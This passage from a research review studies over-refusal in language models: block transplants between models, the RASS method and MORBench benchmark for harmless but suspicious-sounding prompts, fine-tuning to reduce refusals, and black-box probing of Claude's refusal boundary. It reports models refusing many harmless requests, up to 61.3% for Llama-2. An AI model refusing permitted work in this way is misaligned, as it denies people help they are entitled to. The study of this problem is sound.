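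The evidence that blocks interact is stronger. In the Llama pair, the eight blocks transplanted one at a time produced 3 refusals in total on TwinPrompt, while all eight together produced 21. Layers 20 to 23 produced none on their own but added 9 when they came last. Steady accumulation could explain this, if each block pushes the model towards refusal but few replies change until the combined push is large enough. Which block tips a reply would then depend on the order of replacement, so it would be a mistake to credit that block with the whole effect. Testing all 256 combinations of the eight blocks on the 30 prompts would take 7,680 replies and show each block's effect with every combination of the others.

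A hybrid of two models can also behave unlike either of them. In *Represented but misread* (2026), moving some of a fine-tuned model's activations into its base model lowered a score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model scored −0.04. A transplant therefore measures what a component does in the model that receives it, which may differ from what it did in the original model.

### Harmless prompts near the refusal boundary

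Other researchers look for prompts close to the point of refusal so they can train models to stop refusing the harmless ones. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) present a method for this, called RASS, in their EMNLP paper *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*. A language model writes harmful requests in seven languages and rewrites each as several harmless requests that still sound suspicious. A moderation step removes any that remain harmful.

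RASS then ranks the candidates by their activations, reduced to a few dimensions. Let v be the direction from the average harmful request to the average harmless request that several models refuse. A candidate x scores

cos(g(x) − g_harm, v)

where g(x) is its reduced activation and g_harm is the harmful reference point. The 100 highest-scoring prompts for each language and each of 12 categories form a benchmark of 8,400 prompts, MORBench.

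Llama-2-7B refused 61.3% of the selected English prompts, compared with 6.0% of the unselected pool. The increase was much smaller for other models; for example, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model went from 5.2% to 8.8%. The score measures direction rather than distance from a boundary, and each model gave one deterministic reply per prompt. The 61.3% rate could therefore come from prompts near the boundary or from a mixture of prompts far from it on both sides. Repeated sampling would distinguish these two cases.

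Pan and colleagues also trained two models on 2,400 selected prompts, with GPT-4o's answers as the preferred replies, and compared the results with training on randomly chosen prompts from the same pool. The table gives refusal rates on harmless prompts.

| Model and test set | Before training | Random prompts | Selected prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2, MORBench | 32.6% | 32.3% | 31.8% |
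| Llama-2, OR-Bench | 76.5% | 75.1% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5, MORBench | 25.4% | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| Qwen2.5, OR-Bench | 52.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% |

The selected prompts did better than random ones in all four comparisons, but only by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points, and the trained models still refused most of what they had refused before. The OR-Bench test has about 1,000 prompts, so each rate has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points. The comparison also leaves out harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether the models became more willing to answer those. *EmoRSS* (2026), which deals with refusals triggered by emotional wording, compares methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as steering activations or lowering the probability of refusal tokens.

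RASS needs access to activations, which companies don't provide for their closed models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found candidate requests for Claude Opus 5 using only its replies. Another model wrote the requests. When it worked from a written description of what was wanted, 10% were usable, meaning that Claude clearly refused at least once in four tries. When it instead had to infer the difference between example requests that Claude had declined and ones that Claude had always answered, 70% were usable. Some of those may be requests that Claude always refuses, so finding the ones it refuses about half the time would still take repeated sampling.
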